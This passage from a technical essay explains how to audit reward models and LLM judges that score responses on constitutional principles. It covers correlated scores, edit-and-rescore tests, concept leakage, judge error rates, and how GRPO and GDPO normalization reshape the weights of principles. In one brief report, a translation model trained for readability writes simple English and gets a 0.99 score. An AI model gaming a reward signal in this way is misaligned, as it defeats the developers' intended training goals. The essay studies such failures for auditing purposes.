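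Haldar and colleagues have better evidence from the judge models' internal activity. They identified features, or recurring patterns in that activity, that were more common either on summaries the experts rated highly or on ones they rated poorly. Two sets of features picked for the same criterion, each from a different half of the data, overlapped by 86% in Gemma and 83% in Qwen. For different criteria, the overlap fell to 62% and 40%. The models therefore processed each criterion differently, though with much in common.

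Several differences between the studies could explain why one found a near-total merger and the other didn't. The summary study used narrower criteria and newer judges, and a judge can check a summary's consistency against the article. Developers can most easily change the number of calls. Feuer's judges scored everything in one reply, while Haldar's scored one criterion at a time. If a judge praises an answer's correctness and then scores its style in the same reply, the praise is still in its context and may affect the style score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main runs for this reason, citing research on halo effects in people and related effects in language models.

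There is little direct evidence on whether scoring each principle in a separate call helps. Feuer and colleagues rescored correctness, conciseness and style in isolation. The scores changed dramatically but the ranking of models stayed largely the same, so they concluded that joint scoring hadn't caused the failures. That conclusion doesn't quite apply to auditing training, where the gap between two responses to one prompt matters, because those gaps can change a lot without changing the ranking of a dozen models. Cho and colleagues asked for one kind of value at a time and still found entanglement, so separate calls can't fully prevent it. An auditor with access to the judge can test this by scoring the same sample of responses jointly and separately, then comparing the two correlation matrices.

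### Sources of entanglement and attempts to remove it

Some entanglement comes from the wording of the criteria. The judge instructions in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* defined correctness partly as following the user's requests about style. They also stated that "Short answers typically score higher on correctness", and that short answers typically score higher on conciseness. A judge that followed these instructions would produce related scores even if it didn't confuse the two criteria. Rewriting the criteria takes little work, and an outsider who has read them can suggest changes.

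Scoring heads can inherit a halo effect from the human ratings they learned to predict. Wang, Dong and colleagues clarified the rating guidelines, added raters and discarded about half the annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the initial collection to 0.79 in the final data. Verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness in the final data, compared with 0.26 in the first HelpSteer, but the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose. The responses had also changed, so we can't tell how much of either shift came from better rating.

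Heads can also become entangled because they share an internal representation. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained attribute heads and an overall preference head together on one representation. With Mistral 7B as the base, the average of the attribute heads picked the better response 79.9% of the time on the benchmark RewardBench, up from 66.0% when the researchers trained those heads alone. They also proved that a high overall preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute score, assuming the two are positively correlated. Joint training helps in choosing responses but has a drawback for an audit, because overall preference can now influence the attribute scores.

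The confusion can predate this training. Cho and colleagues found it in the internal activity of three models both before and after instruction tuning, and suspect that models learn it partly from text that uses "good" for deeds, sentences and objects alike. They tested a remedy by finding the direction in a model's activity that corresponds to moral value and reversing it while the model rated other things. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. But the same intervention lowered the correlation between the model's moral judgments and human norms from 0.92 to 0.68, and removing the direction instead of reversing it hadn't worked reliably. A developer could conceivably reverse the direction only when the judge scores non-moral criteria, though the researchers don't regard suppressing morality as an ideal solution.

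*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds reward heads that are uncorrelated on the data used to produce them. The researchers took about 550,000 pairs of responses, subtracted a model's internal representation of the rejected response from that of the preferred one, and found perpendicular directions that captured the variation in those differences. Each direction became a head. The heads had no labels, so the researchers worked out what each one did by testing it on benchmark categories. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a single head had the top score for humor and shared the top score for user-friendliness. The first head, which captured the most variation, had the best overall accuracy on RewardBench, 73.5%, against 73.3% for an ordinary single-output reward model. That head still measured general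 quality, and the other heads needn't correspond to the principles in a constitution.

ArmoRM's more modest verbosity correction keeps the criteria's names and removes one shared influence, leaving any others in place. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) presents a method that measures how sensitive a judge is to a known bias, such as a reaction to formatting, then shrinks the judge's scores towards a central value and adds random noise. The adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The method is useful for limiting how much confidence anyone can place in a biased difference, but it doesn't try to separate the criteria, so an auditor can't use it to determine which criterion a score belongs to.

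### What entanglement does to weights

Entanglement causes the most trouble when someone estimates weights from rankings, as Gaebler and colleagues did. Suppose an analyst wants to know how much helpfulness and honesty each count, and both true weights are 0.5. In a linear regression, a correlation of r between the two scores multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by

1 / (1 − r²)

At r = 0.9 this is 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it rises by a factor of about 2.3. A standard error that would be 0.05 with uncorrelated scores becomes 0.115, and the 95% confidence interval for each weight widens from 0.40–0.60 to 0.28–0.72. The analyst can no longer tell whether honesty counts for less than half as much as helpfulness or more than twice as much. Recovering the lost precision takes 5.3 times as much data, or about 4,200 rankings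 instead of 800. The formula is exact for linear regression but only a guide for models of rankings.

The factor rises quickly at higher correlations. It is about 9 at 0.94, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2. With five criteria that all correlate with each other at 0.93, it is 11.5 for each weight.

The data still determine the sum of the two weights well. In the example, its 95% interval is 0.90 to 1.10, because when the estimate for honesty is too high, the one for helpfulness tends to be too low. An honest auditor would report the combined weight and say that the split is unknown.

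Weights that a developer sets by hand have no such uncertainty, but they matter less when the scores are entangled. For example, two scores might follow bell curves with the same spread and have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the scores are uncorrelated, swapping the weights changes which of two responses gets the higher reward in about 13% of pairs. At a correlation of 0.9, it does so in about 3%.

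## Testing whether a score responds to what its label names

To find out what a score responds to, an auditor has to change a response and score it again. A low correlation between two scores doesn't show that either one measures what its label names. For example, an honesty score could respond to formal vocabulary and a helpfulness score to bullet points, and the two might still barely correlate.

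### Changing one quality at a time

The auditor edits a response to change one quality and as little else as possible. The score named after that quality should move in the expected direction, and the other scores should not change. Some edits should change only length, layout or wording, to check that these don't affect the scores.

The table gives invented results for an answer about a painkiller. Each number is the change in a score after the edit.

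| Edit to the answer | Honesty | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a justified warning that the evidence is weak | −0.30 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Delete the dosage the user asked for | −0.01 | −0.35 | 0.00 |
| Add advice to take twice the safe dose | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Repeat every point without adding information | +0.01 | +0.18 | 0.00 |

The honesty score passes because it falls when the answer becomes overconfident and barely moves otherwise. The helpfulness score responds to the missing dosage, as it should, but it also rises with padding. The harmlessness score fails because it stays at zero even when the answer becomes dangerous. Zero is correct in three other rows, so only the dangerous answer reveals the failure.

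Deleting the warning arguably also makes the answer less helpful, so before seeing the results, the auditor should write down which scores ought to change. Scoring the unedited answer several times can also help. If its honesty score varies by 0.05 from run to run, a change of 0.03 after an edit can't be distinguished from that variation.

Researchers have mostly tested whether judges ignore things they should ignore, and a score that never changes passes every such test. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore measure both *invariance*, the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that shouldn't matter, and *sensitivity*, the share that change after an edit that should. A judge that gives everything the same mark has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Averaging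 the two figures gives both of these useless judges 0.5.

The researchers tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. With cutoffs chosen to keep invariance at 0.90 or higher, the judges' invariance was 0.945 and their sensitivity only 0.319, so they missed about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed the verdict. All seven were better at noticing that a claim covered more situations (every river basin instead of one) than that it had become more certain, by 0.121 on average. This weakness matters for a criterion such as "does not overstate certainty", which depends on noticing changes in certainty. However, these figures count only changes large enough to flip a verdict, and a training reward can also use smaller shifts in a graded score.

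Testing both additions and removals of a behaviour gives stronger evidence than testing only one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds or strengthens the behaviour in the response with the lower reward, removes or weakens it in the one with the higher reward, and rescores both. A score near the top of its scale has little room to rise but can still fall, so an auditor who only added the behaviour might wrongly conclude that the score doesn't respond to it.

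*DynaCF* (2026) measures how sensitive reward is to surface features. It rewrites the preferred response in a pair to neutralize its formatting, length or tone, leaves the rejected response unchanged, and records how much the reward gap changes and whether the preference flips. When no valid rewrite exists, the method sets the sensitivity to zero. An auditor using this method should log those cases as untested, because a zero would otherwise look like a perfect result.

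### Making the pairs

#### Human ratings

The easiest pairs to get come from data that people have already rated. An auditor can look for two responses with the same ratings for helpfulness, coherence and verbosity but different ratings for correctness, then check which scores differ. This uses real responses and human opinion, but suitable pairs may be scarce. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, so correctness varies only about a third as much among equally helpful responses as it does overall, and part of that remaining variation is rating error.

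Matching also can't account for qualities nobody rated. Chen and colleagues tested simple predictors that read only the surface form of the response pairs a judge would see. On five public datasets, the predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot comparisons. RewardBench's compilers tried to control for length by making preferred responses no longer than rejected ones, so choosing the shorter response was correct for 59.7% of pairs. A score can therefore agree with human labels fairly often without responding to the quality those labels describe.

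#### Rewrites

A language model can produce as many pairs as an auditor wants, for any quality that someone can describe, but its rewrites often change more than the instruction asks for. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on such rewrites, but describes them as imperfect approximations and perfect ones as unattainable.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to cancel many of the unwanted changes by rewriting twice. If a response has the quality, the rewriter removes it and then puts it back. The auditor discards the original and compares the two rewrites:

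effect = average of [score(removed, then restored) − score(removed)]

For responses that lack the quality, the rewriter adds it and then removes it, and the subtraction again runs from "with" to "without".

The researchers tested the method on a quality that a reward model should ignore, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that start with one. One such review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o, the rewriter, changed the opening and also fixed the typos without being asked, which raised the reward to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes an opening vowel appear to lower the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Across the dataset, the error from single rewrites grew as the researchers added more typos, but the double-rewrite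 estimate stayed near zero.

The correction depends on two assumptions. The unwanted changes must be of the same kind in both directions, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the intended change. Typo correction fits the first assumption because GPT-4o fixes typos in both directions. Length may violate it, because a model asked to make an answer more helpful will probably lengthen it, and one asked to make it less helpful will probably shorten it. The final comparison would then still mix helpfulness with length, which is the confusion an auditor most wants to detect. Comparing the average lengths of the two sets of rewrites would reveal the problem.

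Double rewriting also changed the estimates for real reward models. RATE found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than a simple comparison of responses that had each quality with responses that lacked it. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. This casts some doubt on ArmoRM's verbosity correction, which relies on correlations in a dataset. If longer responses in that data were often better, part of the correction penalizes quality.

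RATE measures how a quality affects the total reward, but the same rewrites can test each head separately. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so testing one quality for each of ArmoRM's 19 heads, with 1,000 responses per head, would cost around $45. Someone still has to read a sample to check that the rewrites changed the intended quality, which Reber and colleagues concede is a subjective judgement.

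A small project, *Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models* (2025), used single rewrites to test how two reward models respond to constitutional principles. It took 200 responses that people had rejected, had GPT-4o mini revise each one to follow a principle drawn from a survey of about 1,000 Americans, and scored the results. Both models were most sensitive to "The AI should have good qualities" and "The AI should tell the truth". But revisions generally raised the reward whatever the principle, and the write-up notes that a well-trained rewriter tends to produce highly rewarded text anyway.

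This matters because the project then scaled the sensitivities to add up to 1. Suppose polish alone adds 2 points to every revision, while one principle adds 0.1 and another 0.5. The totals of 2.1 and 2.5 become shares of 46% and 54%, but without the polish the shares would be 17% and 83%. This could be part of the reason the differences the project found between the two models were small. A double rewrite would reduce the problem, and so would a control revision that improves the writing without mentioning any principle.

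#### Altered prompts

An auditor can also keep the response fixed and change the prompt. For example, a recipe should score higher on helpfulness when the prompt asks about cooking than when it asks about history. The response's wording, length and grammar can't explain the difference because they stay the same. This test works only for qualities that depend on the prompt, and a new prompt may alter several of them at once. Changing the prompt also changes ArmoRM's weights, so the auditor has to compare the heads' raw scores instead of the final reward. The sycophancy test described earlier also changes the prompt, but it compares two responses instead of rescoring one.

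### Named scores that carry unnamed information

Computer vision researchers encountered the labelling problem earlier, in *concept bottleneck models*. These models first predict named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, then use them to predict the species. People can inspect the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to a reward model, and ArmoRM's heads and gating network have much the same structure.

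*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed how concepts can carry information beyond what their names describe. A network was trained to output the probability that a handwritten digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5, on a dataset containing neither. The true answer was always "no", so the two concepts should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only these probabilities was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

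Information leaks through the exact probabilities. A 9 might get a probability of 0.03 for being a 4, while a 1 might get 0.001. Both mean "no", but the difference reflects the digit's shape, and the second network learned to use it. Any graded score can leak information this way, including a reward model's honesty score. The researchers finished training the concept network before training the second one, and ArmoRM's developers likewise trained the heads before the gate. That order doesn't prevent leakage, though ArmoRM can exploit it less because it only takes a weighted sum of the scores.

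Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the right answer depended on three facts, but the model had concepts for only two. Perfect scores for those two would be enough to rank a random positive case above a random negative one 87.5% of the time. The trained model reached 99.9%, because training the whole system together had put information about the missing fact into the two named scores. Adding an unlabelled slot for the missing fact didn't reliably capture it. Removing the correlations between concepts failed as well, since two uncorrelated scores can still carry information about each other. The editing test is therefore worth running even on heads that a developer has made uncorrelated.

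Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, illustrate the danger using the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The treatment should depend on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the biopsy concepts covers this, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes the model's hidden estimate of spread.

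The same thing can happen to a reward. Suppose people prefer short answers, no head covers length, and the honesty head tends to score short answers higher. Two answers each deserve 0.6 for honesty, but the head gives the long one 0.5 and the short one 0.7. With a weight of 0.5 on honesty, this gives the short answer a lead of 0.1, which matches people's preference. If an auditor corrects both scores to 0.6, the lead disappears. The honesty scores are now accurate, but the reward predicts people's preferences less well.

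Correcting only some of the scores can also make the reward less accurate, because errors may offset each other. If helpfulness is 0.2 too high, honesty is 0.2 too low and both have the same weight, the reward is correct, and fixing only one score makes it wrong. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured this effect on bird photographs by correcting 50 concepts in 512 random orders. Although they had trained the model to perform well once all 50 were correct, in 91.2% of the orders its predictions were at some point worse than before any corrections. A training penalty for corrections that increase the error reduced this to 51.4%. The harm was usually small, but it was more common when the concepts left out more of what determined the species.

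Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is benign, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model that can use nothing else will be less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users can't fully reconstruct a model's reasoning when the list is incomplete, but blames the list more than the leakage. This defence is sensible for someone who mainly wants good predictions. It helps an auditor much less, because the honesty column still contains information about something other than honesty, whichever is to blame.

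### Error rates for each criterion

For yes-or-no criteria, an auditor can summarize the test with two numbers. The *false-accept rate* is the share of unmet criteria that the judge marks as met, and the *false-reject rate* is the share of met criteria that it marks as unmet. Zhu (2026) measured both for Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, using short science answers assembled from known claims. Each answer contained some of the ten claims on its checklist, often with a similar-sounding sentence in place of a missing one. The judge accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected 0.1% of the present ones.

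These rates also show how much of a criterion's weight survives the judge's mistakes. On average, the judge gave 0.999 for a present claim and 0.104 for an absent one, a gap of 0.895 instead of 1. In general,

effective weight = weight × (1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate)

A nominal weight of 0.4 therefore acts like 0.36. If the judge accepted half of all failures on another criterion and never rejected a success, a weight of 0.4 on that criterion would act like 0.2.

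An overall error rate can hide a few very bad checklist items. Five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, and a developer could start by rewriting those five. Showing that the judge is reliable on an individual item takes many more labels than finding the worst items. Each item had only about six answers that lacked the claim. A judge that makes no mistakes on six such answers could still have a false-accept rate as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. Bringing that upper limit below 5% takes 59 such answers without a mistake.

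Zhu warns against using reliability statistics as a shortcut. KR-20, a common measure of internal consistency, mostly reflects the answers being judged rather than the judge's accuracy. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for perfect ones. In simulations that held the judge's error rate constant, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied.

Weaker judges can do much worse. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5 7B to apply clinicians' criteria to medical conversations. For each of 493 criteria, a language model wrote one response that met it and one that violated it. The judge gave the two responses different verdicts in only 37.7% of the pairs. When the researchers kept the response and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's.

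Those last figures probably exaggerate the failure. A response that never mentions medication can fail both "recommends medication" and "advises against medication", so the verdict shouldn't always flip. The 37.7% is harder to excuse, although some of the written responses may have missed their target. Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, which did better than chance. Some criteria are harder to meet, which would explain part of this, but a judge that relies on the wording of a criterion would produce the same pattern.

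*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* suggests that checking one automated judge against another, though cheaper than collecting human labels, doesn't help much. On a sample from HelpSteer2, four automated judges agreed with one another at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but with the human ratings at only 0.31. The three language models among them, all from 2026, matched the human rating exactly between 39% and 55% of the time, while a baseline that always gave the same rating matched it 60% of the time. On most of the datasets with graded scales, these judges were stricter than people, which lowers exact agreement but does no harm in training if the strictness is constant. Their shared mistakes are more worrying. When the fourth judge, a classifier called Jev, was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with an expected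 50% if their errors had been independent.

### Looking inside the reward model

An auditor with access to a reward model's internals can try to trace where a score comes from. The final step in many reward models is a weighted sum of internal numbers, and each layer of the network adds something to those numbers. The reward therefore splits exactly into one contribution per component, much as it splits into contributions from principles. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) calculated this split for ArmoRM and another reward model, Skywork, then compared it with the change in reward from swapping a component's activity between the preferred and rejected responses.

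The two methods disagreed. Across 64 components, the rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of swapping it averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork pair about helpfulness, a late layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping the equivalent part of the first layer changed the reward by 30 points. Later layers can compensate for one another, but they all depend on the early layers. Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses per quality, so the exact values mean little, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a component with a large contribution has a large causal effect on the reward.

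Nadaf also looked for directions in the models' internal activity that corresponded to named qualities, and pushed the activity along each one. In Skywork, all six directions raised the reward by similar amounts, including confidence (0.77 points per unit) and hedging (0.71). Confidence and hedging should be near opposites, so the directions probably share some broader quality, and their labels need the same editing test as the scores' labels. For ArmoRM, Nadaf averaged the 19 heads into one direction. That is reasonable for studying the whole model, but it can't show whether the honesty head responds to honesty. An auditor would have to repeat the swaps for that head alone, using pairs of responses that differ in honesty and little else.

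## Tracing a training signal to a principle

A score with a valid label can still have no effect on an update. To find out which principle changed the model, an auditor has to trace the scores through the developer's formula, first to the reward and then to the advantage.

### The exact case

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum and the weights are the same for both responses to a prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other and grouping the terms by principle gives

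r(A) − r(B) = w₁[s₁(A) − s₁(B)] + … + w_K[s_K(A) − s_K(B)]

Each term is one principle's contribution, and the contributions add up to the whole gap with nothing left over.

A large weight or a high score does not by itself show that a principle determined which response got the higher reward. If harmlessness has a weight of 0.7 and both responses score 1 on it, it adds 0.7 to each reward and does not change the difference between them. A principle with a weight of 0.05 decides the comparison if it is the only one on which the responses' scores differ.

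Each principle's contribution also depends on which other response is in the comparison. In the painkiller example, response A beat B because it was more helpful, despite being less honest. Compared with a response that matched A on helpfulness and harmlessness but scored 0.2 for honesty, A would lead by 0.06, and the whole lead would come from honesty. The claim "Training rewarded A for being helpful" is therefore incomplete unless the auditor names the other response.

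The formula traces the gap to the judge's scores, which contain errors. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* splits each score into the judge's usual score for responses that fail the criterion, the extra it usually gives to responses that meet it, and an error. Subtracting one response's score from another's removes the first part but leaves the errors in. If the log shows that honesty contributed 0.12, some of that may be due to the judge's errors.

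### ArmoRM's published example

RLHFlow, the project that released ArmoRM, gives sample code and its output on the model card. The prompt asks for synonyms for "beautiful", and the response is a list of nine words, with "stunning" in it twice. The code prints the three largest of the 19 final coefficients, ignoring sign:

| Head | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.199 |
| Verbosity | −0.109 |
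| Instruction following | 0.079 |

Code complexity has the largest weight, which is strange for a question about vocabulary. But these are only weights, and with only one response there is no gap between scores to explain. If two lists of synonyms got the same code-complexity score, that head would contribute nothing to the choice between them.

The top three can also mislead because many of the heads overlap. The gate's 19 outputs sum to 1, and by Wang and colleagues' formulas, the verbosity correction changes only the verbosity coefficient. Code complexity and instruction following therefore account for 0.28 of the total, and the other 0.72 went to heads that the example doesn't print or to verbosity before the correction. Two of the unprinted heads are called helpfulness, and another two, correctness and truthfulness, measure much the same thing. If each of these four had a weight of 0.06,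 their combined weight would be 0.24, more than that of code complexity, but none would make the top three.

The coefficients are even harder to compare because some scores may vary more than others, although the ratings all run from 0 to 1. Suppose one list of synonyms scores 0.02 higher than another on code complexity and 0.30 higher on instruction following. After weighting, these differences contribute 0.004 and 0.024, so the instruction-following head counts six times as much despite its smaller coefficient.

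The strange result raises doubt about what the code-complexity head measures here. The developers trained this head on ratings from a dataset of coding answers and skipped examples that lacked a rating, so it had no training signal for scoring a list of synonyms. Its output on ordinary text is an extrapolation and might track sophistication or length. The gate learned from preference pairs, so it could give weight to any head whose output helped predict the preferred response, even if the head's name didn't suit the text. An auditor could find out more by editing the list and rescoring it, as in the previous section.

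The verbosity correction can be recorded as a separate term or folded into the scores it adjusts. Suppose helpfulness has a gate output of 1 and the correction subtracts half the verbosity score. Response A scores 0.10 higher than B on helpfulness and 0.20 higher on verbosity. With the original scores, helpfulness contributes +0.10 to the gap between A and B, and verbosity contributes −0.10. With the corrected score, helpfulness contributes 0 and there is no verbosity term. Both accounts are exact and give a gap of zero, but only the first shows that A lost credit for its length, so an auditor should use the original scores with the final coefficients.

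### From the reward to the advantage

The advantage, not the reward, sets the size and direction of an update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) calculates it by shifting and rescaling the rewards in a group, so the advantage of response i splits in the same way:

contribution of principle k = w_k × (s_k for response i − average s_k in the group) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, harmlessness has a weight of 0.7 and all four responses score 1. Helpfulness has a weight of 0.3 and the responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The rewards are 0.76, 0.82, 0.88 and 0.94, and the advantages are −1.16, −0.39, +0.39 and +1.16. Harmlessness makes up 82% of the average reward, but all four responses score the same on it, so the whole update comes from helpfulness.

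The weight of 0.3 doesn't matter either. Cutting it to 0.03 makes both the reward differences and σ ten times smaller, so the advantages stay the same. Whenever only one score varies within a group, that score alone determines GRPO's advantages, however low its weight.

Dividing by σ leaves each principle's share of a gap unchanged within one prompt, but it changes how prompts compare. A group whose rewards differ by hundredths can produce advantages as large as one whose rewards differ by tenths. To total a whole batch, an auditor should therefore add up contributions to advantages, because adding up contributions to rewards would understate the principles that made the difference in close comparisons.

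### Normalizing the sum or the parts

A response's individual scores can't be recovered from its advantage. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to write image captions, proves that a response's GRPO advantage depends on its scores only through their sum, if the other responses in the group stay the same. With equal weights, a response scoring 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for honesty gets the same advantage as one scoring 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.9 for honesty.

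*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO also loses information about how many principles a response satisfied. In a group of two responses scored pass or fail on two equally weighted principles, if one response fails both, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one or both. When it passes both, GRPO therefore gives each principle half the credit it would have given for passing that principle alone.

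Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), subtracts the group average from each score and divides by that score's own standard deviation before weighting and adding the results. Passing both tests now gives 1.41, twice as much as passing one. A last step rescales all the totals in the batch to keep the updates from growing as developers add more scores. Until that step, a principle's contribution doesn't depend on the other principles' scores, which helps an auditor.

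GDPO still loses some information. Liu and colleagues say that it would produce non-zero advantages for three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one test and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. With equal weights, however, the two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites and cancel. A zero advantage can therefore hide a conflict between two principles that is visible only in the separate scores in the log.

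#### What a weight of 0.7 means

The order of operations also changes how much each principle counts. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, work out what GRPO does to the weights if every score is put on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

effective weight = nominal weight × (standard deviation of the score / standard deviation of the reward)

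The nominal weight is the one the developer wrote down. GRPO gives a larger effective weight to scores that vary more within a group, while GDPO keeps the effective weights in the same proportions as the nominal ones.

Suppose the judge in the earlier example gives the two most helpful responses 0.99 for harmlessness instead of 1.

| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Advantage under GRPO | Total under GDPO, before the batch step |
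|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | −1.17 | +0.26 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | −0.36 | +0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | +0.36 | −0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | +1.17 | −0.26 |

Under GRPO, the 0.01 difference in harmlessness scores barely changes the advantages, and the model still learns to be more helpful. GDPO scales up that difference until harmlessness varies as much as helpfulness, then applies harmlessness's larger weight. Every advantage changes sign, so training now pushes the model away from its two most helpful responses.

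Which result respects the weights of 0.3 and 0.7 depends on what they are meant to multiply. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that the weights don't specify this. The next table gives the example's multipliers on both scales.

| | Helpfulness, common scale | Harmlessness, common scale | Helpfulness, original scores | Harmlessness, original scores |
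|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.05 | 0.05 | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| GDPO | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.2 | 121 |

GRPO applies the 3-to-7 ratio to the original scores, while GDPO applies it to scores on the common scale. If a developer publishes "harmlessness: 0.7" without saying which scale the weight applies to, readers can't tell how much harmlessness counts.

GDPO's reaction may be what the developer wants if the difference of 0.01 is real and the criterion covers something grave. But if the difference is noise in the judge's scores, the update will mainly reflect that noise. Rescoring the same responses several times would show which it is. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* reports a related problem with using correct labels to rescale scores so that meeting any criterion adds the same amount on average. With a Mistral 7B judge, this rescaling reduced the share of groups ranked entirely correctly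 from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. The paper attributes the drop partly to the division used in rescaling, which magnifies the judge's errors on criteria where its scores for good and bad responses are close together.

#### Evidence from training runs

The alternative also has serious failures. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and one for readability. The scores had equal nominal weights, but readability varied more in the published training curves. GRPO training raised Llama 3.2 3B's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote simple English instead of Japanese and got 0.99 for readability. When the researchers normalized each score separately, readability ended at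 0.69 and accuracy at 0.66. GPT-4o-mini preferred the translations from this version to the original model's 68.8% of the time, while it preferred the GRPO model's translations to the original's 35.6% of the time.

Girgis and colleagues found that a tiny nominal weight can have a large effect. They trained an agent to cross a grid to a goal, with a penalty for stepping on lava. When they summed the rewards before normalizing, a weight of 0.01 on the penalty made the agent avoid lava almost completely, and larger weights changed little. When they normalized each reward separately, adjusting the weight changed the agent's behavior gradually. The cancelling described above is a likely cause, since the lava penalty could be the only reward that varied in any group where every attempt reached the goal or none did.

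So developers have good reasons to normalize separately, and an auditor needs to know whether they did before interpreting any weight. Some methods also change the weights during training, so the number in the configuration file is only a starting point. *JudgePanel* (2026), a method for training a small judge, raises the weight on a score that is behind its target and lowers it on one that is ahead. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) multiplies each prescribed weight by a factor that reflects how much room for improvement remains.

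#### Scores that move together

Choosing the principle whose score correlates most with the advantage is an unreliable way to identify what drives it when the scores also correlate with each other. Suppose helpfulness and honesty are on a common scale, have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and correlate at 0.9. Honesty then has a correlation of 0.92 with the combined signal despite its small weight. Contributions calculated from the formula avoid this problem, but they still can't show whether the two scores measure different things.

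Olaleye and colleagues tried to stop overlapping scores from counting the same variation twice by removing the correlation between the scores before applying the weights. With weights of 1.0 and 0.3, this method gives the second score a negative multiplier whenever the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics experiment, accuracy and correct formatting correlated at about 0.98, so the effective weights became 2.94 and −2.01. The formatting score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training, although anyone who had read only its nominal weight of 0.3 would have concluded that training encouraged correct formatting.

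### Where exact tracing ends

The contribution formula works only if the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. QA-LIGN instead uses the lower of the harmlessness score and the average of all three principles. A response that scores 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.6 for honesty and 0.2 for harmlessness therefore gets a reward of 0.2, determined by harmlessness alone.

It is harder to divide the reward gap between two responses among the principles. A second response might score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 and have a reward of 0.6. If the auditor starts with the first response and changes harmlessness from 0.2 to 0.9, the reward rises by 0.57, and changing the other two scores then lowers it by 0.17. If the auditor changes the other two scores first, the reward stays the same, and changing harmlessness then raises it by 0.40. The total is 0.40 either way, but the amount attributed to harmlessness depends on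 the order of the changes.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each principle's contribution over every possible order. Here it gives +0.48 for harmlessness, −0.05 for helpfulness and −0.03 for honesty. These figures add up correctly, but they depend on a fairness convention that training doesn't use. Reporting that the low harmlessness score capped the reward would be clearer. Minimum rules work quite well for this kind of explanation. For example, when the lowest grade sets the score of a QA-LIGN dimension, an auditor can tell from the log which question limited the score, unless several questions tie.

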